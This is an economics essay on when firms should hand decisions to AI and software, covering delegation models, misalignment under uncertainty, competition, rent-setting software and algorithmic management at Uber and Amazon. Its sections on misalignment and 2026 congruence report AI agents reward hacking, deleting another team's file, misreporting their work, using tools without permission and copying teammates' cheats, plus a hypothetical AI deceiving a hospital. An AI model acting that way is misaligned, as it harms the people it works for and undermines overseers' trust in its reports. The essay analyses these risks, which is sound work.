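With the cost curve used here, the bank never does best with an unreliable AI, because its payoff under AI authority first falls and then rises with E. If a slightly worse AI would help the bank, switching the AI off would help it more. The bank can gain from an antagonistic AI, however. For example, when b = 0.8, E = 0.5 and the officer is in charge, an AI whose fallback package is worth nothing to her raises her success rate from 60% to 80% and the bank's payoff from 0.74 to 0.82. The package might be worth nothing to her because it leaves her with all the paperwork. A bank would probably find it easier to pay her a bonus for good loans that the AI missed, but the model covers only who has the final say and leaves out bonuses.

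### Moving the branch's knowledge to head office

The officer's effort is valuable because she can learn things the bank can't learn without her. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued in 1945 that an economy's central planner could never gather the scattered, often unspoken knowledge of people on the spot, so those people had to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for local decisions. It can turn local knowledge into records that a firm can copy and move, and it lets head office process far more of them.

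Their model concerns who should own a business's assets, and the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open. In one example, a manager who owns her café within a chain has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. She should own the café if the knowledge exists only in her head, since head office couldn't run it well without her. But if the chain can record what she knows, head office can own both the café and the information needed to run it.

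Head office then gains from coordinating its cafés. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by a factor λ, and her autonomy is the share of the value before coordination that she could realise alone. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if λ is above 1 + 3 × autonomy, which is 1.6 when autonomy is 0.2.

The amount that head office can process matters too. With 100 cafés and the same autonomy, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.4 if head office can keep track of only 50 of them. If AI lets it track all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. (These conditions are sufficient, so central ownership may also win below them.)

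Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their early examples from retailing. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell shops when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. These cases show that firms take decisions away from local managers once headquarters can get the information it needs. They are weaker evidence about AI, since both firms used much simpler software. The growth of national chains, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite, has other causes too.

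Central control also doesn't determine whether people or software end up with real authority. At Mrs. Fields, the shop manager no longer decided when to bake. People at head office controlled the rules, but they could hardly have judged every shop's batches. The software made the individual decisions, as a credit model does.

Some knowledge will be hard to transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that people still do better at reading faces and voices, and on rare cases for which little data exists. They expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves. Communication delays can also favour local control, as with Mars rovers, which can't wait for instructions from Earth. Law and public preference may keep some decisions with people even where a machine would do as well.

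The loan officer may slow the process herself. If she writes down everything she notices about local businesses, the bank will need her less next year, so she has a reason to keep some of it to herself. The bank has a reason to reward her for sharing it or to find another way to collect it.

### When nobody knows how well aligned the AI is

Athey and colleagues assume that the AI picks what is best for the bank whenever it has an answer. A real buyer can't be sure of this. AI researchers call a system "misaligned" if its objectives don't match those of the people it works for. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) criticise older delegation models for treating the subordinate's bias as known.

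Two systems with the same expected congruence can carry very different risks. Suppose a bank is choosing between two systems to decide 10,000 loans, both with an expected congruence of 0.95. The first always earns 95% of the best possible profit, so the bank loses a predictable 5%. The second has a 95% chance of earning the best possible profit on every loan and a 5% chance of earning nothing on any of them.

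*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies the extreme version, in which the AI either helps as much as it can or does as much harm as it can without getting caught. In the paper's example, a hospital chooses which patients should have a risky heart procedure. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores -1, and leaving any patient untreated scores 0. The hospital knows what share of patients need treatment, so it can reject any claim from the AI that contradicts this. It also chooses which facts about patients to give the AI.

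Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the hospital gives the AI one fact that singles out 10% of them. The AI can then get at most that 10% treated. It can't make a case for treating the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need it, and the hospital knows that only 30% of all patients do. The hospital can therefore gain or lose at most 0.1. If it gives the AI enough information to single out 30% of patients, both limits rise to 0.3.

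Each patient handed to the AI adds as much possible gain as possible loss, so a hospital that cares only about the average result should let the AI decide for every patient if the chance of misalignment is below one half, and for none if it is higher. Limiting the AI to 10% of patients makes sense for a hospital that can't accept mistreating more than that.

A misaligned AI can do more damage when the hospital's own records are less informative. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. The AI instead reports that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known total of 40%, so the hospital believes the report and treats only the 60% who don't need it. Full trust is now best only if the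 chance of misalignment is below one third. If the chance is between one third and one half, the hospital should let the AI single out only 20% of patients.

Lenders would need to be more cautious, because a bad loan usually costs more than a good one earns. If a good loan earns £500 and a bad one loses £9,500, then by the same reasoning the break-even chance of misalignment is 5% instead of 50%. However, Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI is as harmful as possible, and a slightly misaligned system would do much less damage. They also mention a different approach by Chen and colleagues (2024), which mixes tests with real tasks so that the AI can't tell them apart. This can expose a misaligned system if the firm runs enough tests and the system's memory of them is imperfect.

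Herrmann and colleagues prove that trusting an AI with every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Trusting it with one kind of decision can be worthwhile despite a good deal of misalignment if the AI is much better informed, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. This favours mandates that cover one type of decision at a time. Such mandates suit a credit model better than an AI agent, because an agent can bring about situations that the firm didn't foresee when it set the mandate. Herrmann and colleagues use "reach" to mean the range of problems a system can take on, and give high-stakes automated negotiation as an example of where greater reach may lead.

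### Congruence in 2026

Companies can now look up some evidence on how AI agents behave. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its measures is "reward hacking", which is how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

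These differences are large enough to change a firm's decision. In the bank example with b = 1, suppose the AI has an answer for 95% of applications but its picks are no longer always the best. Giving it the final say then beats having no AI only if its picks earn more than 94.5% of the best possible profit on average. If each cheat wiped out the profit on a loan and nothing else went wrong, an agent that cheated 4.1% of the time would clear this threshold, but one that cheated 8.0% of the time would not.

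A cheating rate measures congruence only indirectly, though. Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to detect cheating, so they may offer more chances to cheat than normal office work. Some cheats would cost a firm almost nothing, and others far more than the profit on one decision. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

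Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in a different setting, where models had to break into simulated computer systems under set rules. All five models it tested tried to get round the rules without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI it used to look for cheating may have missed some cases.

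A more capable model can also be less congruent. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Zeff (2026) writes in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and at asking permission before continuing. It sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when that might be unsafe.

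In Aghion and Tirole's terms, e rose and α fell. A firm's earnings from an unsupervised system depend on e times α, so raising e from 0.90 to 0.95 adds nothing if α falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The dishonesty would also put an officer who relies on the agent's own account of its work in the position of Dessein's head of lending, except that the officer wouldn't know the size of the bias.

OpenAI held the model back despite having a commercial reason to release it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. So a vendor may find improving congruence worth a delay, at least when it discovers the problem in its own tests before customers do.

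An agent that scores well alone may do worse when a firm runs many agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had gone through, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

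Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and those that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new task later. A loan officer who turns down one agent's doctored file may therefore also need to remove it from the records that other agents can read.

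## Does competition force firms to delegate?

A bank that doesn't trust its software can keep loan officers in charge, but whether it can afford to do so depends partly on what other banks do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies with strict human oversight will fall well behind those that give AI substantial control, perhaps too far behind to compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that replacing human managers with AI decision-makers will soon seem "inevitable" because any firm that refuses will immediately lose ground.

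Both papers are mainly about how humanity as a whole might lose control to AI. Each spends only about a paragraph on this argument about firms, and neither measures the effect. The argument needs four premises:

- AI makes the decision better, faster or more cheaply than a person.
- Human review uses up most of that advantage.
- Markets reward the advantage soon enough to hurt firms that go without it.
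- The mistakes that review would have caught cost the firm little, or cost it late, or cost somebody else.

The premise about mistakes matters only where review catches some of them. If the AI's decisions are better even when nobody checks them, a firm has no reason to pay for checking.

### Does review cost more than it saves?

Both papers forecast that AI will make better decisions than humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect this eventually for investments, supply chains and resource allocation. They also point out that a firm can copy software for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. AI may therefore be cheaper even where its decisions aren't better.

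Human review can reduce an AI's advantage even if it takes no time. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Zhong (2025) in which several people or machines work on a decision in turn, and each may correct an existing mistake or introduce a new one. In the model, whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new mistakes should go last. Suppose a bank uses a loan officer and software to check loan files, one in ten of which contains a mistake. The officer corrects 60% of mistakes but introduces mistakes into 2% of correct files, a ratio of 30. The software corrects 80% and introduces mistakes into 1%, a ratio of 80. If the software works alone, 2.9% of files end up wrong. If the officer then reviews its work, 3.1% do, because she introduces slightly more mistakes than she corrects. If she goes first and the software checks her work, 2.1% do. Her work therefore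 helps the bank only if she goes before the software. Hadfield and Koh think people should probably still go last given the current state of AI, but they don't consider this inevitable.

A firm can also keep a good deal of human judgement by reviewing only some decisions. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in which letting the AI decide alone whenever its confidence was high enough came close to the best possible arrangement. A bank that sent its officers only the tenth of applications on which the software's confidence was lowest would keep most of the speed of full automation. This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

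Competition affects the choice less than the two papers imply. Suppose an officer's review adds £20 to the cost of a loan, counting her time and the customers who won't wait, and prevents £30 of losses on average. The bank should keep the review however fierce the competition is, because a rival that drops it saves £20 and loses £30. If better software leaves only £10 of losses for the review to prevent, the bank should drop it, even if the bank has a monopoly.

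What a monopoly can do is keep a review that doesn't pay, because its managers like being in charge or because nobody has done the sum. A bank with thin margins can't carry that cost for long. Competition also raises the £20, since impatient customers have somewhere else to go. And thinner margins shrink the stake in each decision. In the model of Aghion and Tirole, halving the profit from the best loan would halve how often the officer works out the right package. (A bank with thin margins also has less to absorb a bad loan with, which is a reason to check more.)

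Competition could push a bank into a mistake because bad loans take time to go bad. If the £30 of losses arrives after two years, avoiding it is worth about £25 today to an owner who wants a 10% annual return, so the review still pays. To an owner who needs 25%, it is worth only about £19, so the bank drops the review. A bank whose rivals have been undercutting it may be short enough of cash to need the higher return. Even a patient bank will drop the review if it sells half its loans to investors and bears only £15 of the losses.

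Hadfield and Koh note that firms using copies of the same AI agent may make the same errors. A firm loses business mostly when it does worse than its competitors, so a bank whose software misjudges loans to restaurants may suffer little if every other bank's software makes the same mistake. A bank that pays loan officers to catch the error will look more expensive to run than its rivals until the restaurants close and the other banks' loans go bad.

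### What competition did to human managers

Economists have studied whether competition makes head offices hand decisions to managers further down. In theory, it could encourage delegation because it makes delay more costly and because managers who fear bankruptcy may work harder for the firm. But it could also discourage delegation, because thinner margins reward effort less and because head office can learn more by watching a larger number of rivals, so it needs its own managers' knowledge less.

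For *Does product market competition lead firms to decentralize?*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2010) surveyed plant managers by telephone at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries. Interviewers asked how much managers could invest without head office's permission, and how much say they had over hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. To try to measure real as well as formal authority, interviewers asked managers who said a decision was theirs but needed sign-off how often head office gave it, and asked for examples of refusals.

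Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy where there was more competition, whether competition was measured by imports, the industry's profit margins or the number of rivals the manager named. Going from no competitors to five or more was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in the autonomy index, which averages four scores that each have a standard deviation of 1. The researchers compare this rise to the difference in autonomy between Germany and the United States. The study looks at plants at one point in time, so something else about these industries could explain both the competition and the autonomy.

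Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, get closer to cause and effect by studying the free trade agreement between Canada and the United States. It came into force in 1989, after an election that its supporters could easily have lost. Tariffs had protected some American industries from Canadian competitors much more than others, so the agreement increased competition more for some firms. The data cover 230 large manufacturers and 1,524 of their divisions between 1986 and 1999. For a firm with the average tariff of 4%, the agreement raised the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive by 0.32, or 6%, which is about one more direct report at every third firm. It also cut the number of positions between the chief executive and a division head by 0.15, or 11%, which is about the same as moving one division head in six up a level.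 When Guadalupe and Wulf reran the analysis as though the agreement had begun a year early, they found no significant effect.

A chief executive might flatten a hierarchy to watch the divisions more closely rather than to delegate. Guadalupe and Wulf think delegation is the better explanation, because division managers' pay also rose. A boss with more subordinates also has less time to check each of them.

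*Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2007) examines which firms delegate. In its model, a head office can learn about a new technology by watching other firms, or it can leave the decision to a manager who knows more but has his own aims. The less it can learn from others, the more it should delegate. In French and British data from the 1990s, firms delegated more if they were young, close to the technological frontier, or in industries where firms differed a lot from each other, though this too is a correlation. The French data measured delegation by whether a firm ran its units as separate profit centres, and the British data by how much power managers had over hiring, according to the review *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013).

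Delegation may also have helped firms cope with a crisis. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (2016), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found that firms that had given power to plant managers before the Great Recession later outperformed centralised ones in the hardest-hit sectors. They think this is because local information and quick action matter more in a crisis. In the published version (2021), they add that decentralisation will be the wrong choice in many environments.

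How much of this applies to AI depends on why competition led firms to delegate. If it did so by making delay expensive, it should favour software at least as much as plant managers. If it did so by making managers afraid for their jobs, the effect won't carry over to software, which has no job to lose. Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms doing something new delegated more than standard businesses, where head office could learn by watching others. That pattern might even reverse for AI, which learns largely from records of what others have done, so its training covers standard businesses best. I therefore expect software to gain authority first in the kind of firm that gave its human managers the least.

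The effects are also modest, such as a rise of 0.2 in the index or one division head in six moving up a level. None of these studies shows centralised firms disappearing. Japanese firms in the survey by Bloom and colleagues were relatively centralised, even though Japanese manufacturers have had plenty of competitors.

### Gaining from a promise not to override

Firms sometimes delegate because it changes what their rivals do. Economists call this strategic delegation, and Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings. The number of flats each lets is 120, minus a fifth of their own weekly rent in pounds, plus a tenth of the other's. If each landlord sets the rent that earns them the most, given the other's rent, both charge £400, let 80 flats and collect £32,000 a week.

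Now the first landlord installs software that always matches the second landlord's rent, and the second landlord knows it. The second landlord can no longer win tenants from the first by undercutting, so the second landlord's best rent rises to £600. Each lets 60 flats and takes £36,000. They have made no agreement, but £600 is the rent they would have chosen if they had fixed prices together.

The first landlord gains only if it leaves the software alone. But once the second landlord charges £600, the first can profit most by overriding the software and charging £450, which brings in £40,500. If the second landlord expects that, it won't raise its rent. The first landlord therefore profits from making its own overrides difficult, which is an exception to the earlier conclusion that firms have little reason to give software a right they can't take back. The commitment has to be believable,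 though, and a mandate that the landlord can withdraw overnight may not be.

The same logic applies to bargaining, where a firm often does better by sending someone who is less desperate for a deal. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a person's. If both sides send agents that would rather walk away than concede, they may lose deals that would have benefited both.

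RealPage, an American company that sells rent-setting software to landlords, shows how this can look in practice. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging in *United States v. RealPage* that competing landlords gave the company private data about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could also have the software automatically accept recommendations within preset limits, without approval from anyone at the building. According to the complaint, RealPage encouraged landlords to use this feature and made rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting one. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said its customers were free to reject its recommendations.

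That freedom is formal authority. How much real authority the landlords kept depends on how often they used it and what they lost by doing so, and RealPage had its own reasons to want fewer overrides. Suppose it sells to both landlords in the example. When the first landlord overrides the software and charges £450, that landlord gains £4,500 a week, but the other's takings fall by £9,000, so RealPage's customers are worse off as a group. Hadfield and Koh warn that a seller could indirectly bring about collusion in this way, by supplying agents that keep prices high. They also cite laboratory and real-world studies in which separate pricing algorithms reached prices above the competitive level.

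In a settlement announced by the Justice Department in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software sets rents, and to train its models only on such data that is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned rents between competing users, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Landlords can still let software set their rents. If they keep doing so at the same rate, speed and convenience were probably the main reasons they used it. If fewer do, they may have been paying for weaker competition, which is nearly the opposite of competition forcing them to delegate.

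### Why reorganising takes so long

The premise that markets will soon reward delegation has the weakest support. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, argues that the benefits of AI agents will lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years. An employee can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but using an agent to negotiate purchases requires the firm to change. Someone has to explain the task to the agent and make sure it tries to do what was asked. The agent also has to deal with other people's agents, get information from colleagues who may prefer to keep it, and satisfy customers, suppliers and regulators. Bryan considers the last of these the hardest. An agent could write a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than anyone could understand, but a human may have to sign it, and it isn't obvious that she should be liable for something she can't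 fully read.

He compares this with farming in 1885. A farmer could have guessed that electricity would light the kitchen and that a car would make it easier to get to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics. Thirty years later, many farmers still didn't have them.

Partial changes can also bring no benefit, which makes it hard for a firm to learn by changing a little at a time. Aghion and colleagues describe a study by Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) of eleven practices in American steel mills, including incentive pay, teamwork and job rotation. Production lines that introduced one or two ran no better, while lines that introduced many together became significantly more productive. A bank that buys an AI agent but keeps its old approval rules, job descriptions and bonuses may see no gain and conclude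 that further changes would bring little benefit.

Current figures fit this picture fairly well. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. The technology hardly stood still in the meantime. Bryan cites a benchmark on which the best AI systems could handle tasks of about two hours in mid-2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in November 2026 that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. (Both figures give the time a skilled person would need for a task that the AI completes half the time.)

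These figures make it unlikely that firms across the economy are already losing out badly by keeping people in charge, but they don't refute the competitive argument. A firm that uses AI may only be asking a chatbot for advice, so the figures don't show how many firms let AI make decisions. McKinsey's 37% is the share of companies that noticed an effect, and that effect could be growing at each of them. Profits are also a poor measure of competitive pressure. If banks save £20 a loan and competition forces them to pass the saving on to borrowers, their profits don't change, but a bank that didn't make the saving would be in trouble.

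A shortage of people who can check agents' work may also slow delegation. A firm that checks every decision can delegate only as much as its staff can review, however cheap the agents become. But a firm can also choose to check less. The software company that He and colleagues studied let more changes through without human review as the load on its reviewers grew. A shortage of reviewers can therefore either limit delegation or make it less supervised.

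New firms don't face most of these obstacles. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect existing markets to adapt in steps, with agents first assisting people, then replacing them in some tasks, and finally prompting a redesign of the work. New markets could start with the redesign. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about organisation in general, that a newcomer can adopt a whole set of practices that fit together, while an established firm has to change many at once. A new lender with no branches and three loan officers, for example, has nothing to reorganise. Established firms may therefore face pressure from newcomers before they face it from old rivals, and the pressure should be strongest where starting a business is cheap. An online shop could face it within months, while a bank has some protection because its challengers need a licence.

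## What happened when software took over decisions about workers?

If software gains authority first where human managers had the least, ride-hailing apps and warehouses are good places to look. Taxi dispatchers and shift supervisors had little say over the business as a whole, but they decided who got the good jobs, who got a warning and who was dismissed. Algorithmic management is the use of software to do this work by assigning, evaluating, paying, disciplining or dismissing workers. Some of it uses AI, but a simple program that fills in the weekly rota also counts.

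### How many firms use it

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) gave the first representative figures from employers in several countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about 15 kinds of tool that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Its policy brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the share of managers whose firms had such tools:

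| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm that only records its workers' hours counts as a user, so the 90% for the United States can include firms that don't let software decide anything. Across all six countries, 14% of managers said their firms used software to penalize poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance.

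Most managers liked the tools. In the OECD survey, 60% said their decisions had improved, because they had more information, could decide faster and had more autonomy. The gain in autonomy is a little surprising, since the software at Mrs. Fields Cookies took autonomy away from shop managers. Managers in the survey may have gained autonomy because head office interferes less when it can see their results on a screen.

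But 28% of the managers who used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for wrong decisions, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic will struggle to think of a better decision, and Aghion and Tirole expect a manager in that position to approve whatever she is given. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, though the OECD says researchers still need to measure how well these work.

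### Assigning, paying and rating

Uber's software assigns trips in batches. According to the compliance firm ComplyCloud, it groups the nearest drivers and passengers and works out the best match within the group. Uber's managers hold the formal authority, because they can change what counts as a good match. The software has real authority over each trip, because a passenger won't wait while somebody checks the match. Uber also saves the wages of dispatchers. If a dispatcher needed 30 seconds per trip, a city with 100,000 trips a day would need about 105 dispatchers working eight-hour shifts without a break.

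Drivers can turn down trips, but that right may be of little use to them. Drivers in about a dozen countries told the campaign group Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

Software also sets the fare and the driver's share of it. Uber's managers have formal authority over pay, and the firm saves the cost of negotiating with each driver. It may also pay drivers less. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons in a Dutch class action by the foundation WIE International, alleges that Uber unlawfully lets software decide, without human involvement, which trips drivers are offered and what they earn. The foundation is suing on behalf of drivers in seven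 countries. Its economic consultants estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% lost an average of £5,337.

These are a claimant's provisional estimates, and no court has ruled on them. They are based on trip records obtained through drivers' access requests, and drivers who had lost money may have been more likely to request their records. Even if the estimates are right, Uber's managers, rather than the software, may have decided to pay drivers less. The managers choose the pricing system's objective, so they probably have real authority over average pay, while the software has real authority over individual fares. A bank divides authority in much the same way when it sets the cut-off score for its credit model.

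Ratings save the firm even more supervision, because customers do the watching for free. Managers decide what a low rating leads to, and software applies the rule to each worker. This can become a form of discipline that nobody in particular imposes. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system had cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount. A supervisor might have excused the sick rider. (She might also have punished the striker on purpose.)

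### Warnings in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon took automated discipline further in its warehouses. In *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires workers for "productivity"* (2019), Colin Lecher of The Verge reported on a letter in which an Amazon lawyer explained how the company managed a warehouse in Baltimore. The system tracked each worker's productivity and "time off task", which is how long they went without scanning anything. According to the letter, if a worker fell short, the system generated a warning and eventually a dismissal "without input from supervisors". Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process.

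The warehouse dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. That is 12% of the about 2,500 full-time staff it had when Lecher wrote, but probably a smaller share of everyone who worked there during those months, because of turnover.

On this description, the supervisor has formal authority because she can stop a warning. She also knows things the scanner doesn't record, such as that a conveyor jammed or that somebody felt faint, but she has real authority only if she is free to act on that knowledge. It would help to know how often supervisors stop a warning, and what happens to one who excuses half her team. Amazon's supervisors spend less time watching people and keeping records, and the company needs less judgement from them.

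Amazon describes a larger role for managers. In his April 2021 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, wrote that the company judges performance over a long period and that managers coach workers who are on course to miss a target. He said Amazon dismissed less than 2.6% of employees for being unable to do the job. That June, the company began averaging time off task over a longer period so that one bad day would count for less.

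Both accounts could be accurate. The manager may well have the conversation and decide how it goes, while the software decides which of her workers needs one. If she relies on the software, a worker it never flags is in little danger from her, but a worker it flags every week needs her to keep making exceptions.

Amazon's lawyer wrote the letter to answer a former worker's claim that the company had fired him for activity that labour law protects. Saying that the software had made the decision helped Amazon's case, because a productivity score doesn't measure a worker's activism. Uber faced a different law and argued the opposite, that people had decided. Companies' statements about who decides are therefore weak evidence when the companies are trying to win a lawsuit.

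### Who deactivates an Uber driver?

Uber permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, so they could no longer earn anything through the app. The drivers took the company to court in Amsterdam. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone, so the case depended on whether a person had really been involved.

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. It said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and that internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's output.

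The lower court accepted that people had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The quotation comes from Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers where one member had advised the drivers' lawyer. The appeal court held that software alone had made the decision about three of the four drivers, but not about the fourth, because Uber had interviewed that driver before deactivating the account.

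It makes sense to look for an interview, because a reviewer who reads only the software's fraud signals can confirm that they are there, but a driver might explain that a road was closed or that the passenger asked for a detour. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The court found that Uber, which had the records, hadn't shown what difference the reviewers made, not that they never changed an outcome.

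Uber also wanted to keep its fraud rules secret, because drivers who knew them could get round them and competitors could copy them. The worry is fair, but the court thought it didn't justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on this and two related rulings, explains that Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, had to disclose which factors went into a decision and roughly how much each counted. The orders covered matching and fares as well as fraud. Metikoš regrets that the court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone. The limit excludes workers whose manager makes the final decision but relies heavily on an algorithm. It also gives firms a reason to keep a person signing off on decisions, since a firm that can defend that sign-off in court has less to explain.

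Six months later a lower court found that Uber still hadn't complied in the case of two drivers. It had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing meaningful about the software. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information on purpose to protect its business model.

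The €825 million fine of August 2026 concerned a larger group of drivers and incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. The systems also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the Dutch regulator, permanently deactivated some of them. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French privacy regulator that received the original complaint, described a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

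Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator set the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of European privacy regulators, records that Uber has stopped the violations and that its appeal is pending.

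If an investigator who costs €40 an hour had spent two hours on each of those 126 drivers, the reviews would have cost about €10,000 for the year. A company of Uber's size can afford that, which weakens cost as an excuse for automating permanent deactivations. Automation probably saves far more on temporary suspensions, which are likely to be much more common. They are also urgent, because a driver who is cheating can continue while his file waits for a reviewer.

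A temporary suspension is a form of contingent delegation, since a person can lift it later. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the company later cleared nearly half of those, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The true rates could be lower, because Human Rights Watch campaigns on the issue and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But where companies do clear people, someone evidently has the power to overrule the software and uses it, though the worker has already lost income by then.

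### Why it happened here first

Managing drivers and warehouse workers involves a huge number of small, similar decisions. Uber might earn a few euros from a trip, so it wouldn't be worth paying someone to choose the driver. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss checks less when less is at stake. Here the firm has almost nothing at stake in each decision, though the stakes add up over millions of trips.

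These firms also had the data, because phones record where drivers are at every moment and scanners record each item a worker handles. When the French regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company in December 2023, it described software that flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one and logged pauses of one to ten minutes. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would predict, a head office with this data has less need for a supervisor's impressions. It is easy to trust the data too much, though, because scanners measure speed very well but don't record when a worker helps a new colleague.

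Workers also bear much of the cost of mistakes. Suppose Uber wrongly suspends a driver for four days. He loses €600, but Uber loses only €20, because other drivers take most of his trips. Suppose also that one suspension in 20 is wrong, and that a €10 review of each case would prevent the wrong ones. Each review would save drivers €30 on average and Uber €1. The review would be worth about three times what it costs, but Uber would lose €9 on each one it paid for.

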